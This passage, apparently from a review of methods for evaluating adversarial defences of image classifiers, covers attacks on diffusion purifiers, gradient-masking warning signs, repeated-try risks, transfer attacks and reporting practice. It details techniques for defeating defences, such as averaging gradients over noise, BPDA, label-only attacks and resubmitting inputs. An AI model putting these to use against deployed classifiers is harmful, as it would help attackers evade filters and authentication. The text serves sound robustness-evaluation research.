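Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with ten purifications per image.

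| Purifier and attack | Average accuracy per purification | Images correct in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, no attack | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| DiffPure, PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffPure, DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |
| GDMP, no attack | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| GDMP, PGD with EOT | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| GDMP, DiffHammer | 41.64% | 27.54% |

Selecting draws may not fully explain DiffHammer's clear win, since two attacks designed for transfer between models came within about three points of it on DiffPure without selecting draws. The paper's theorem on the failure of EOT is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the best average loss with the best loss on one group of draws, weighted by the group's size, and doesn't compare how often the resulting images fool the defence.

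These experiments also used faulty gradients. Kassis and colleagues later corrected the gradients and reran DiffHammer and the ordinary EOT attack on 256 images, again with ten purifications.

| Purifier and attack | Correct in all ten | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, ordinary attack | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure, DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP, ordinary attack | 7.03% | 16.80% |
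| GDMP, DiffHammer | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that selecting draws doesn't help and can do harm. They argue that accurate gradients already steer the whole purification process towards wrong answers. Their proof shows that EOT estimates the gradient of the average correctly, but it doesn't rule out cancellation within that average. They dismiss differences in the middle column as random variation, yet the gap of 18 images on DiffPure is large for chance alone. The results may be mixed because attacking a subset of draws is better suited to causing one failure in ten than a majority of failures, though on GDMP it didn't help with either.

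The objection is therefore plausible, but EOT is still the default attack. Selecting draws is worth trying when the gradients fall into groups that point in different directions.

### What repeated tries do

A random defence may classify an adversarial image correctly once and wrongly the next time. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent tries succeed at least once with probability

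$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An image with a 20% chance of success on one try has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The attacker doesn't have to improve the image or see more than the predicted label. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until a parent gives in.

The formula applies to each image separately, so using the average success rate in it can be badly misleading. DiffPure's average accuracy under DiffHammer was 42.54%. If every image had that chance of surviving a try, only 0.02% would survive ten. The measured figure was 22.66%, because some images survive nearly every try and others almost none.

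To estimate the risk from $n$ tries, an evaluator has to purify each image at least $n$ times. Wang and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer. If $m$ of $N$ purifications lead to a wrong answer, the best unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving $n$ tries is

$$\binom{N-n}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}$$

This is the chance that $n$ results picked at random from the $N$ contain no failure. With two failures in ten, the estimate for five tries is 22%, whereas $0.8^5$ gives 33%.

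Some misclassifications occur without any attack. In DiffHammer's first table, DiffPure classified only 76.56% of unperturbed images correctly in all ten purifications. A test with repeated tries should also report this clean accuracy. Kassis and colleagues report clean accuracy for a single purification alongside attacked accuracy for many, which makes the attack's effect look larger.

### Extra tries hidden in the attack

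Kassis and colleagues also varied the number of purifications in each check, using 100 attack iterations.

| Purifier | Purifications per check | All correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% |
| DiffPure | 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% |
| GDMP | 1 | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| GDMP | 10 | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | 128 | 5.47% | 32.81% |

In the rows with one purification, the attacker can still have up to 100 tries, because the attack checks its current image at every iteration and stops at the first success. An image that fails on only 5% of draws would almost certainly fail at least one of 100 checks. DiffHammer's algorithm likewise returns the lowest robustness it records at any iteration. If the code takes this minimum for each image separately, "correct in all ten" can mean correct in as many as 1,500 purifications.

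These figures can therefore underestimate robust accuracy against an attacker with one or ten tries. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) avoids the problem by generating the adversarial images first and then testing them with fresh noise. Robust accuracy on images from DiffAttack was substantially higher in this retest than during the attack.

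Liu and colleagues' protocol comes closer to measuring a fixed number of tries, because it purifies only the final image 20 times and counts the attack as successful if any of the 20 answers is wrong. Under this protocol, Kassis and colleagues measured 30.86% for DiffPure and 10.55% for GDMP with corrected gradients and 20 attack iterations, so repeated tries remain a serious weakness even without the extra checks.

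### Majority votes

A defender can make the output less random by purifying the image several times and taking the most common label. This helps with images that fail in fewer than half the runs and harms those that fail in more. With 11 runs, a 30% chance of failure falls to 8%, but a 60% chance rises to 75%.

In the table above, voting over 128 purifications raises DiffPure's accuracy from 35.16% to 47.72%. The attack on the 128-vote version also averaged its gradients over 128 samples instead of ten, so a weaker gradient doesn't explain the rise. Much of the gain probably comes from removing the advantage the attack gets from extra tries. When Lee and Kim combined many purification runs and tested only the final adversarial image, robust accuracy stayed about the same, while clean accuracy rose by up to eight points.

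Voting takes less time than the number of runs suggests, because a graphics card can process the runs together. Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds for one CIFAR-10 purification, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128. They also attacked the voting defence with smooth, low-frequency changes, which left at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet. The attack limits these changes by a measure of perceived similarity and sets no cap per pixel, so the results belong to a different threat model from the 8/255 figures.

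### When the threat model should allow repeated tries

Repeated tries belong in the threat model when they take few resources, carry little risk, and need to succeed only once. A spammer can send the same image to a filter thousands of times, and the filter may keep no record of earlier attempts. Wang and colleagues test five tries for a face-recognition login that locks after five failures. Testing a single try is reasonable if the attacker gets only one chance, or if each failure alerts someone who can respond.

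A single-try result is also the right one for comparing a random purifier with a static model, because the static model returns the same label every time an image is resubmitted. Lucas and colleagues recommend making defences deterministic so that attackers gain nothing by resubmitting. But a white-box attacker who knows the fixed noise can tailor the perturbation to it, as the drop from 88% to 67% for DiffPure suggests.

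A defender could instead compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same noise and the attacker can't predict it. Resubmitting an identical image would then be useless, but changing one pixel by a single level would produce new noise and give the attacker another try. Any limit on tries therefore has to apply to each submitter rather than each distinct image.

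## Checking the attack and reporting the result

Even with a correct gradient and enough noise samples, an attack usually fails on some images. Those images may have no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have another fault. Some faults are visible in the results, and the evaluator can find others by running attacks that don't differentiate the defence.

### Warning signs of a masked gradient

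Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each contradicts the rule that an attacker with more knowledge or freedom should do at least as well as one with less. Any of these results is good evidence that the attack is weak, but an evaluation can be badly wrong even when none of them appears.

An iterative attack should fool at least as many images as a one-step attack, because it can take the same step and then improve on it. If it fools fewer, it may be stuck at a local maximum of the loss, or its steps may be too large. When Shi and colleagues evaluated their purifier, the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method was often stronger than the iterative attack PGD, and a better iterative attack later broke the defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each iteration and trying smaller steps if the loss often moves in the wrong direction. Comparing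 the two attacks won't reveal a misleading gradient if it affects both equally.

A black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs, should not beat a white-box attacker, who could ignore the weights and run the same attack. Thermometer encoding showed this sign of obfuscated gradients, since adversarial images computed on another model fooled it more often than its designers' white-box attack did. It helps to study the images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. However, black-box attacks often need over 100,000 queries and tend to do badly against randomised defences, so their failure is weak evidence that a defence works.

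An attack with no limit on the perturbation should reach 100% success, because it can replace the image with one from another class. Even a budget of half the pixel range lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. The evaluator has to adjust the attack's settings for this test, because twenty steps of 2 levels can move a pixel by at most 40 levels, however large the budget. Passing the test is weak evidence that the gradient is sound, since even a very rough direction can ruin an image when the budget is large.

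Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points within the budget. Carlini and colleagues start far from the image and sample closer after each success, using a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. At 300,000 samples per image, that is 30 million classifications. ADP makes 210 network calls per prediction, so it would need 6.3 billion calls. Finding no adversarial examples this way is also uninformative. If they filled a billionth of the allowed region, a million samples would have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting one.

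The last sign is that a larger budget does not make the attack more successful. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows. But accuracy can also fall smoothly when the gradient is poor. In the earlier two-pixel example, the identity attack on a 40-step purifier gained a quarter of what the full gradient gained. Accuracy under that attack would fall steadily as the budget grew, but reaching any given accuracy would take four times the budget needed with the full gradient.

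Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking a version of the model without the defence. For a purifier, the evaluator can set the number of inner steps to zero and check that the attack reproduces the static model's known robust accuracy. The evaluator can then add the steps back a few at a time to see where the attack begins to weaken.

### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of debugging into six automatic tests, each of which checks the attack for one known bug.

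| Indicator | Trigger | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the input gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss differs by an average of 10% or more at 100 points very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten iterations brought at least 1% of the total improvement | more iterations or larger steps |
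| Transfer failure | the image fools the model under attack but not the real defence | attack a closer copy of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation | change the loss |

The first two tests need only about ten images, and the evaluator runs them before the attack. The next three come after the attack. If none of them reveals a fault and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack on another small sample.

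Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong or open to this kind of failure, using 100 images for each. They also ran APGD with two losses: cross-entropy, which uses the predicted probabilities, and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which uses gaps between the raw scores. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After the fixes |
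|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

An evaluator should run the attack with both cross-entropy and DLR, because neither loss is reliably better. Defensive distillation makes the classifier so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, but DLR still works well because it uses the raw scores. Cross-entropy was much stronger than DLR against the two defences that reject suspicious images.

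The last indicator also flagged six recent defences with no known flaw. For each, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable because of these failures, but they don't support this with a stronger attack that lowers the accuracy. An unconstrained attack can get stuck far from the original image, in a region that an attack with a budget of 8/255 would never enter. Its failure is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the reported accuracy is wrong.

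The indicators are less useful for test-time defences. The first one detects a gradient that underflows to zero but misses a detached gradient, which isn't zero. The suggested fix for a missing gradient is BPDA with the identity, which is often a weak attack on a long inner loop. The convergence test can also end up dividing zero by zero, because the loss never changes if the purifier cancels every move the attacker makes. The code must count that case as a failure.

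### Attacks that use only the predicted label

Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, which a defence has to return even if it makes its gradients and confidence scores useless to an attacker. One of them, RayS, changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, and uses the labels to find how large that amount must be to reach another class. It then reverses the change for blocks of pixels, searching for a direction in which a smaller amount is enough.

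Croce and colleagues used RayS to attack anti-adversaries, a defence that Alfarra and colleagues proposed in 2022. The defence takes the static model's predicted label, changes the image with two gradient steps that make the model more confident in that label, and then classifies the result. Raising the confidence in a label cannot change which label comes first, so apart from rare numerical errors the defence predicts the same label as the static model on every input and can't add any robustness. However, it makes the model extremely confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and causes numerical problems for PGD. It also hinders score-based attacks such as Square, which tries random square patches and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the right label.

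Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RayS, with 10,000 queries per image, reduced this to 66.6%, the same accuracy as the static model under that attack. A transfer attack with APGD reduced both accuracies to 63.7%.

The designers had also tried decision-based attacks, and measured 86.0% accuracy for both the defence and the static model. Accuracy without any attack was 88.0%, so the attacks had barely worked on the static model, which APGD could reduce to 63.7%. Their failure on the defence was therefore not evidence that it was robust. An evaluator can catch this mistake by running every gradient-free attack on the static model as well, because they already know roughly what the attack should achieve there.

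### Transfer attacks and the images they return

The results for Hedge Defense show that the strength of a transfer attack can depend heavily on the model used to make its images. The defence's inner loop raises the classifier's loss summed over all classes. Wu and colleagues expected this to weaken wrong answers more than right ones, because they expected wrongly classified images to have stronger gradients. The defence had 65.9% robust accuracy on images made to attack the static model, above that model's own 63.0%, but only 61.1% on images made to attack a copy of the defence with five inner steps instead of 20.

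The shorter copy still pushes the image in roughly the way the real defence will, so the attacker can find perturbations that survive purification. It also runs about four times as fast as the full loop. Carlini and colleagues also advise choosing a source model as similar to the defence as possible, and say that adversarially trained models and groups of several models are good sources. The static model isn't always the best source. In the evaluation by Qian and colleagues, adversarial images made with the defence's own static model were less effective than those made with another adversarially trained network, which suggests that the static model's gradients were masked too.

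Even with a good source model, a transfer attack can overstate a defence's robustness if the attack library returns the wrong images. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which inflated SODEF's measured robustness. This is harmless when the attack targets the model under test, but misleading when the images are then used to test another model. If the static model withstands the attack on 63 of 100 images, the defence is tested on 63 unperturbed images, most of which it will classify correctly, and 37 adversarial ones, some of which it may also classify correctly. The defence will therefore almost always seem at least as robust as the static model.

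The table compares this with keeping the highest-loss image every time, for three defences that Croce and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Failed attacks return clean images | Highest-loss images kept | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 60.9% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Mao and colleagues | 67.0% | 63.9% | 59.4% |
| Hedge Defense | 69.2% | 65.9% | 63.0% |

For SODEF and the defence by Mao and colleagues, the attack's losses and restarts also changed, so only the Hedge Defense row shows the effect of the returned images alone. The error also explains why some designers found AutoAttack, usually the stronger attack, less effective than plain PGD in transfer tests.

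Pintor and colleagues found the opposite fault in PGD as implemented in four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All four returned the last image of the run, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Evaluators should therefore save the best image themselves.

### When knowing the defence doesn't help

An adaptive attacker can always use a non-adaptive attack, so knowing the defence should never make the attack weaker. If a designer's adaptive attack is no stronger than an ordinary transfer attack, the most likely explanation is that the adaptive attack is badly designed.

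Hwang and colleagues' adaptive attack on AID-purifier did no more damage than transferring images from the static model. The attack used a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the output of the second network, which rates how perturbed an image looks. This sum doesn't account for where purification will move the image. When Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defence with APGD and BPDA, its robust accuracy was lower than under transfer on all three datasets.

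| Dataset and budget | AID-purifier, direct attack | AID-purifier, transfer | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.8% | 56.0% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 18.2% | 32.3% | 23.3% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 29.1% | 62.0% | 10.5% |

On the first two datasets, the purifier makes the classifier less robust. On SVHN, the house-number photographs, it still adds almost 19 points. Croce and colleagues then attacked the SVHN defence with 1,000 iterations and ten restarts, which lowered its robust accuracy to 25.0%. The remaining gain of 14.5 points may well be partly real, though the drop suggests that a stronger attack could reduce it further.

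The more serious problem is that the baseline, the static model, scores only 10.5%, which is very low for a model trained on attacked images. Croce and colleagues say that standard adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with over 40% robust accuracy and 86% clean accuracy. That classifier would be a better choice than the weak model with AID-purifier, which also makes inference take about 40 times as long.

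### An order of work

Croce and colleagues recommend starting with transfer and black-box attacks, then attacking the full defence with gradients, and then using BPDA when gradients fail. Later work on diffusion purifiers supports this order but adds several checks.

1. Write down the threat model, then measure the static model and a strong static alternative under it.
2. Compare the computed gradient with finite differences, and switch off the inner loop to check that the attack reproduces the static model's result.
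3. Transfer high-loss images from the static model, from other robust models and from a shortened copy of the defence.
4. Run Square and RayS on both the defence and the static model.
5. Attack the whole defence using its full gradient, with several losses and restarts. For a long purifier, choose the settings on a version with fewer steps and use checkpointing for the final run.
6. If the defence is random, average the gradients over its noise and try PGD as well as APGD. A fixed seed can help to find out why an attack fails.
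7. If the full gradient is missing or useless, try BPDA with the identity, with the intermediate images and with part of the loop kept.
8. Double the iterations and the noise samples separately. Then test the final images with fresh noise.
9. Design at least one attack around the way this particular defence works.

The transfer attacks come early because they take little compute and can refute a claim before anyone spends days working on gradients. The full gradient comes before BPDA because designers have often wrongly assumed that a purifier couldn't be differentiated. PGD is on the list because APGD, which Croce and colleagues found reliable in most cases, can be much weaker against a random purifier unless it uses very many noise samples.

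A new attack also needs testing, since it's easy to write one that never works. Carlini and colleagues suggest running it on a defence that other attacks have already broken, or on a model built to be weak. If a designer changes the defence after seeing the results, the adaptive attack has to account for the change. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the final test of a model on data not used to develop it.

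### What to report

The main result should be the worst case for each image over all attacks. Let $c_i(a)$ be 1 if the defence still classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ images,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_i(a) \;\le\; \min_a\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i(a)$$

The right side is the accuracy under the single best attack. The left side is often lower because different attacks fool different images. If one attack fools 40 images out of 100, another fools 35, and 25 images are fooled by both, the attacks leave 60% and 65% accuracy separately but 50% together. The difference is usually small in practice. For a large version of SODEF, with a reported accuracy of 71.28%, a transfer attack left 65.02%, and combining it with AutoAttack left 64.20%. This is more than two points below the static model's 66.56%.

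If a defence is randomised, taking the worst case over many attacks gives the attacker extra tries, so the evaluator should choose one final image per input and test it with new random numbers.

A report should give the robust accuracy, the clean accuracy, and the static model's result under attacks of similar strength. The static model inside the defence isn't always a fair comparison, as the SVHN case shows, so the report should also include the best static model available. For an earlier defence, it should cite the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured. For anti-adversaries this is 63.7%, although Croce and colleagues list the 66.6% from RayS in their main table.

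To show that the attack has converged, the report should give the accuracy for at least two iteration counts and at least two noise sample counts. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in 100 to 1,000 iterations with a step size of one pixel level, but they cite a case that needed a million. A flat accuracy curve shows only that more iterations or samples of the same attack won't help, as with PGD on the unconverged equilibrium model.

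The report also has to specify which backward pass the attack used, whether the full gradient, a version with fewer steps, the adjoint method, or BPDA with a named substitute. "White-box PGD" alone could describe either the attack that left DiffPure with 74% robust accuracy or the one that left it with 47%.

Designers also often omit inference time. The nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as their static models. Running times depend on the hardware and the code, so it helps to report the number of network calls as well.

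Finally, other researchers need the code and the trained model. Re-implementing the 2018 defences took Athalye and colleagues five times as long as attacking them. Croce and colleagues had to write Hedge Defense themselves and train their own model for the defence by Chen and colleagues.

### Whether a costly gradient is a defence

Some researchers accept that their defences hide the gradient and argue that this is worthwhile if it makes attacks expensive enough. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, make this case against a white-box attacker. They reason that BPDA works because most purifiers return something close to their input, and that EOT works because it can differentiate each random transformation. They therefore want a purifier with four properties:

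- It does not change the classifier's answers on normal images.
- Its output is far from its input.
- It is random.
- It is not differentiable.

They built two such purifiers, which apply a form of image compression and then randomly rescale or distort the image. In their tests, fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA combined with EOT.

None of the four properties makes adversarial examples rarer. They only make them harder to find with two particular techniques, and an attacker can also transfer images or estimate the slope of the average loss from the outputs. Qiu and colleagues tested only targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label. They expect untargeted attacks to fail in the same way, but those succeed with any wrong label, so they are easier for the attacker and, as Athalye and colleagues point out, harder to defend against.

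Athalye and colleagues argue more generally that a defence is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds rather than one. They consider it meaningless to cap the attacker's computation artificially, for example at fewer than several thousand iterations. Carlini and colleagues likewise see few realistic threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 iterations but not 1,000.

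Lengthening the inner loop is a particularly poor way to increase the attacker's computation, because doubling its length doubles the time for every ordinary classification as well as for each attack step. The defender has to run the longer loop on every image, while the attacker runs it only on the images worth attacking. Croce and colleagues leave open whether a defence could impose more computation on the attacker than on the defender. Noise does this to some extent, because the attack may need 20 samples for each step where the defence needs one. But a white-box attacker can do this work in advance, on private hardware.

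The argument is stronger when the attacker can only send a limited number of queries to a service. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, designed a defence for this setting. The service returns the right top label but alters the probabilities, within a limit, so that a gradient estimated from them points away from the true one. The defence has no randomness for the attacker to average out and adds about 15% to the inference time.

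With a limit of 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 12.75/255 on CIFAR-10, the defence cut Square's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71%. The defence is designed to slow the attack, but it isn't clear that slowing it caused this drop. Successful attacks took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence, so most of the failed attacks probably got stuck rather than running out of queries when they were close to succeeding. In a separate measurement along Square's path, the direction implied by the altered scores was on average only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. An attacker moving 27 degrees off course still makes 89% of the progress per step, so the angle alone doesn't explain the drop.

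The adaptive tests are also less demanding than they sound. One applies EOT, which averages repeated answers, to a defence that always gives the same answer. With ten repeats per image, this could waste most of the queries. The other reverses the search direction when progress stalls. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the two succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of images respectively, while the ordinary ℓ∞ version of Square succeeded on 33.83%. If the adaptive tests also used the ℓ∞ norm, they were weaker than an attack that was not designed for this defence.

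Like anti-adversaries, the defence also leaves the class boundaries unchanged. A decision-based attack such as RayS would therefore get the same labels as without it, and adversarial images transferred from another model would work as well as before. Javeri and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that use scores, which they consider the greater threat because they usually need fewer queries. But an attacker can choose any attack the service allows, so the defence should be judged by its result against the one that takes the least effort.

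Whether making an attack harder to run counts as robustness depends on the threat model. If the attacker has the weights, slower gradients don't count, and the evaluation should run until the attack stops improving. If the attacker has only query access, a limit of 1,000 queries is meaningful when the service enforces it, including against someone who opens several accounts. The designer can then report the success rate of score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks within 1,000 queries. This is a narrower claim than robust accuracy at 8/255, and the two are not directly comparable.

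### Tools and leaderboards

Software can catch some of these mistakes without analysing the defence. By 2022, AutoAttack printed warnings when it detected randomness or zero gradients. By then, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack, also flagged entries on which Square found more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks. This flag would catch the unconverged equilibrium model, on which Square did far better than the gradient attacks. It could easily miss the anti-adversary defence, which disrupts both Square and PGD, and random defences, which weaken most gradient-free attacks.

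Other tools search for a better attack automatically. Adaptive AutoAttack, by Yao and colleagues, tries many combinations of losses and settings. Pintor and colleagues note that it beats AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. Their own indicators instead help find out why a particular attack failed. Pintor and colleagues say adapting an attack to a defence, or choosing a loss that avoids bad local optima, is hard to automate. A run that triggers no indicator has avoided six known mistakes, but a stronger attack may still lower the defence's accuracy.

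Leaderboards are even less useful for test-time defences. The RobustBench rules that Croce and colleagues described in 2022 excluded models with zero gradients, randomised models and models that optimise during inference. Most of the purifiers discussed here fall into at least one of those groups. The rules make sense for a standard test, since AutoAttack's result would be unreliable on such models, but they leave the evaluation of these defences to their designers and to outside researchers who choose to check them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues put the ratio at one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers proposing a defence.
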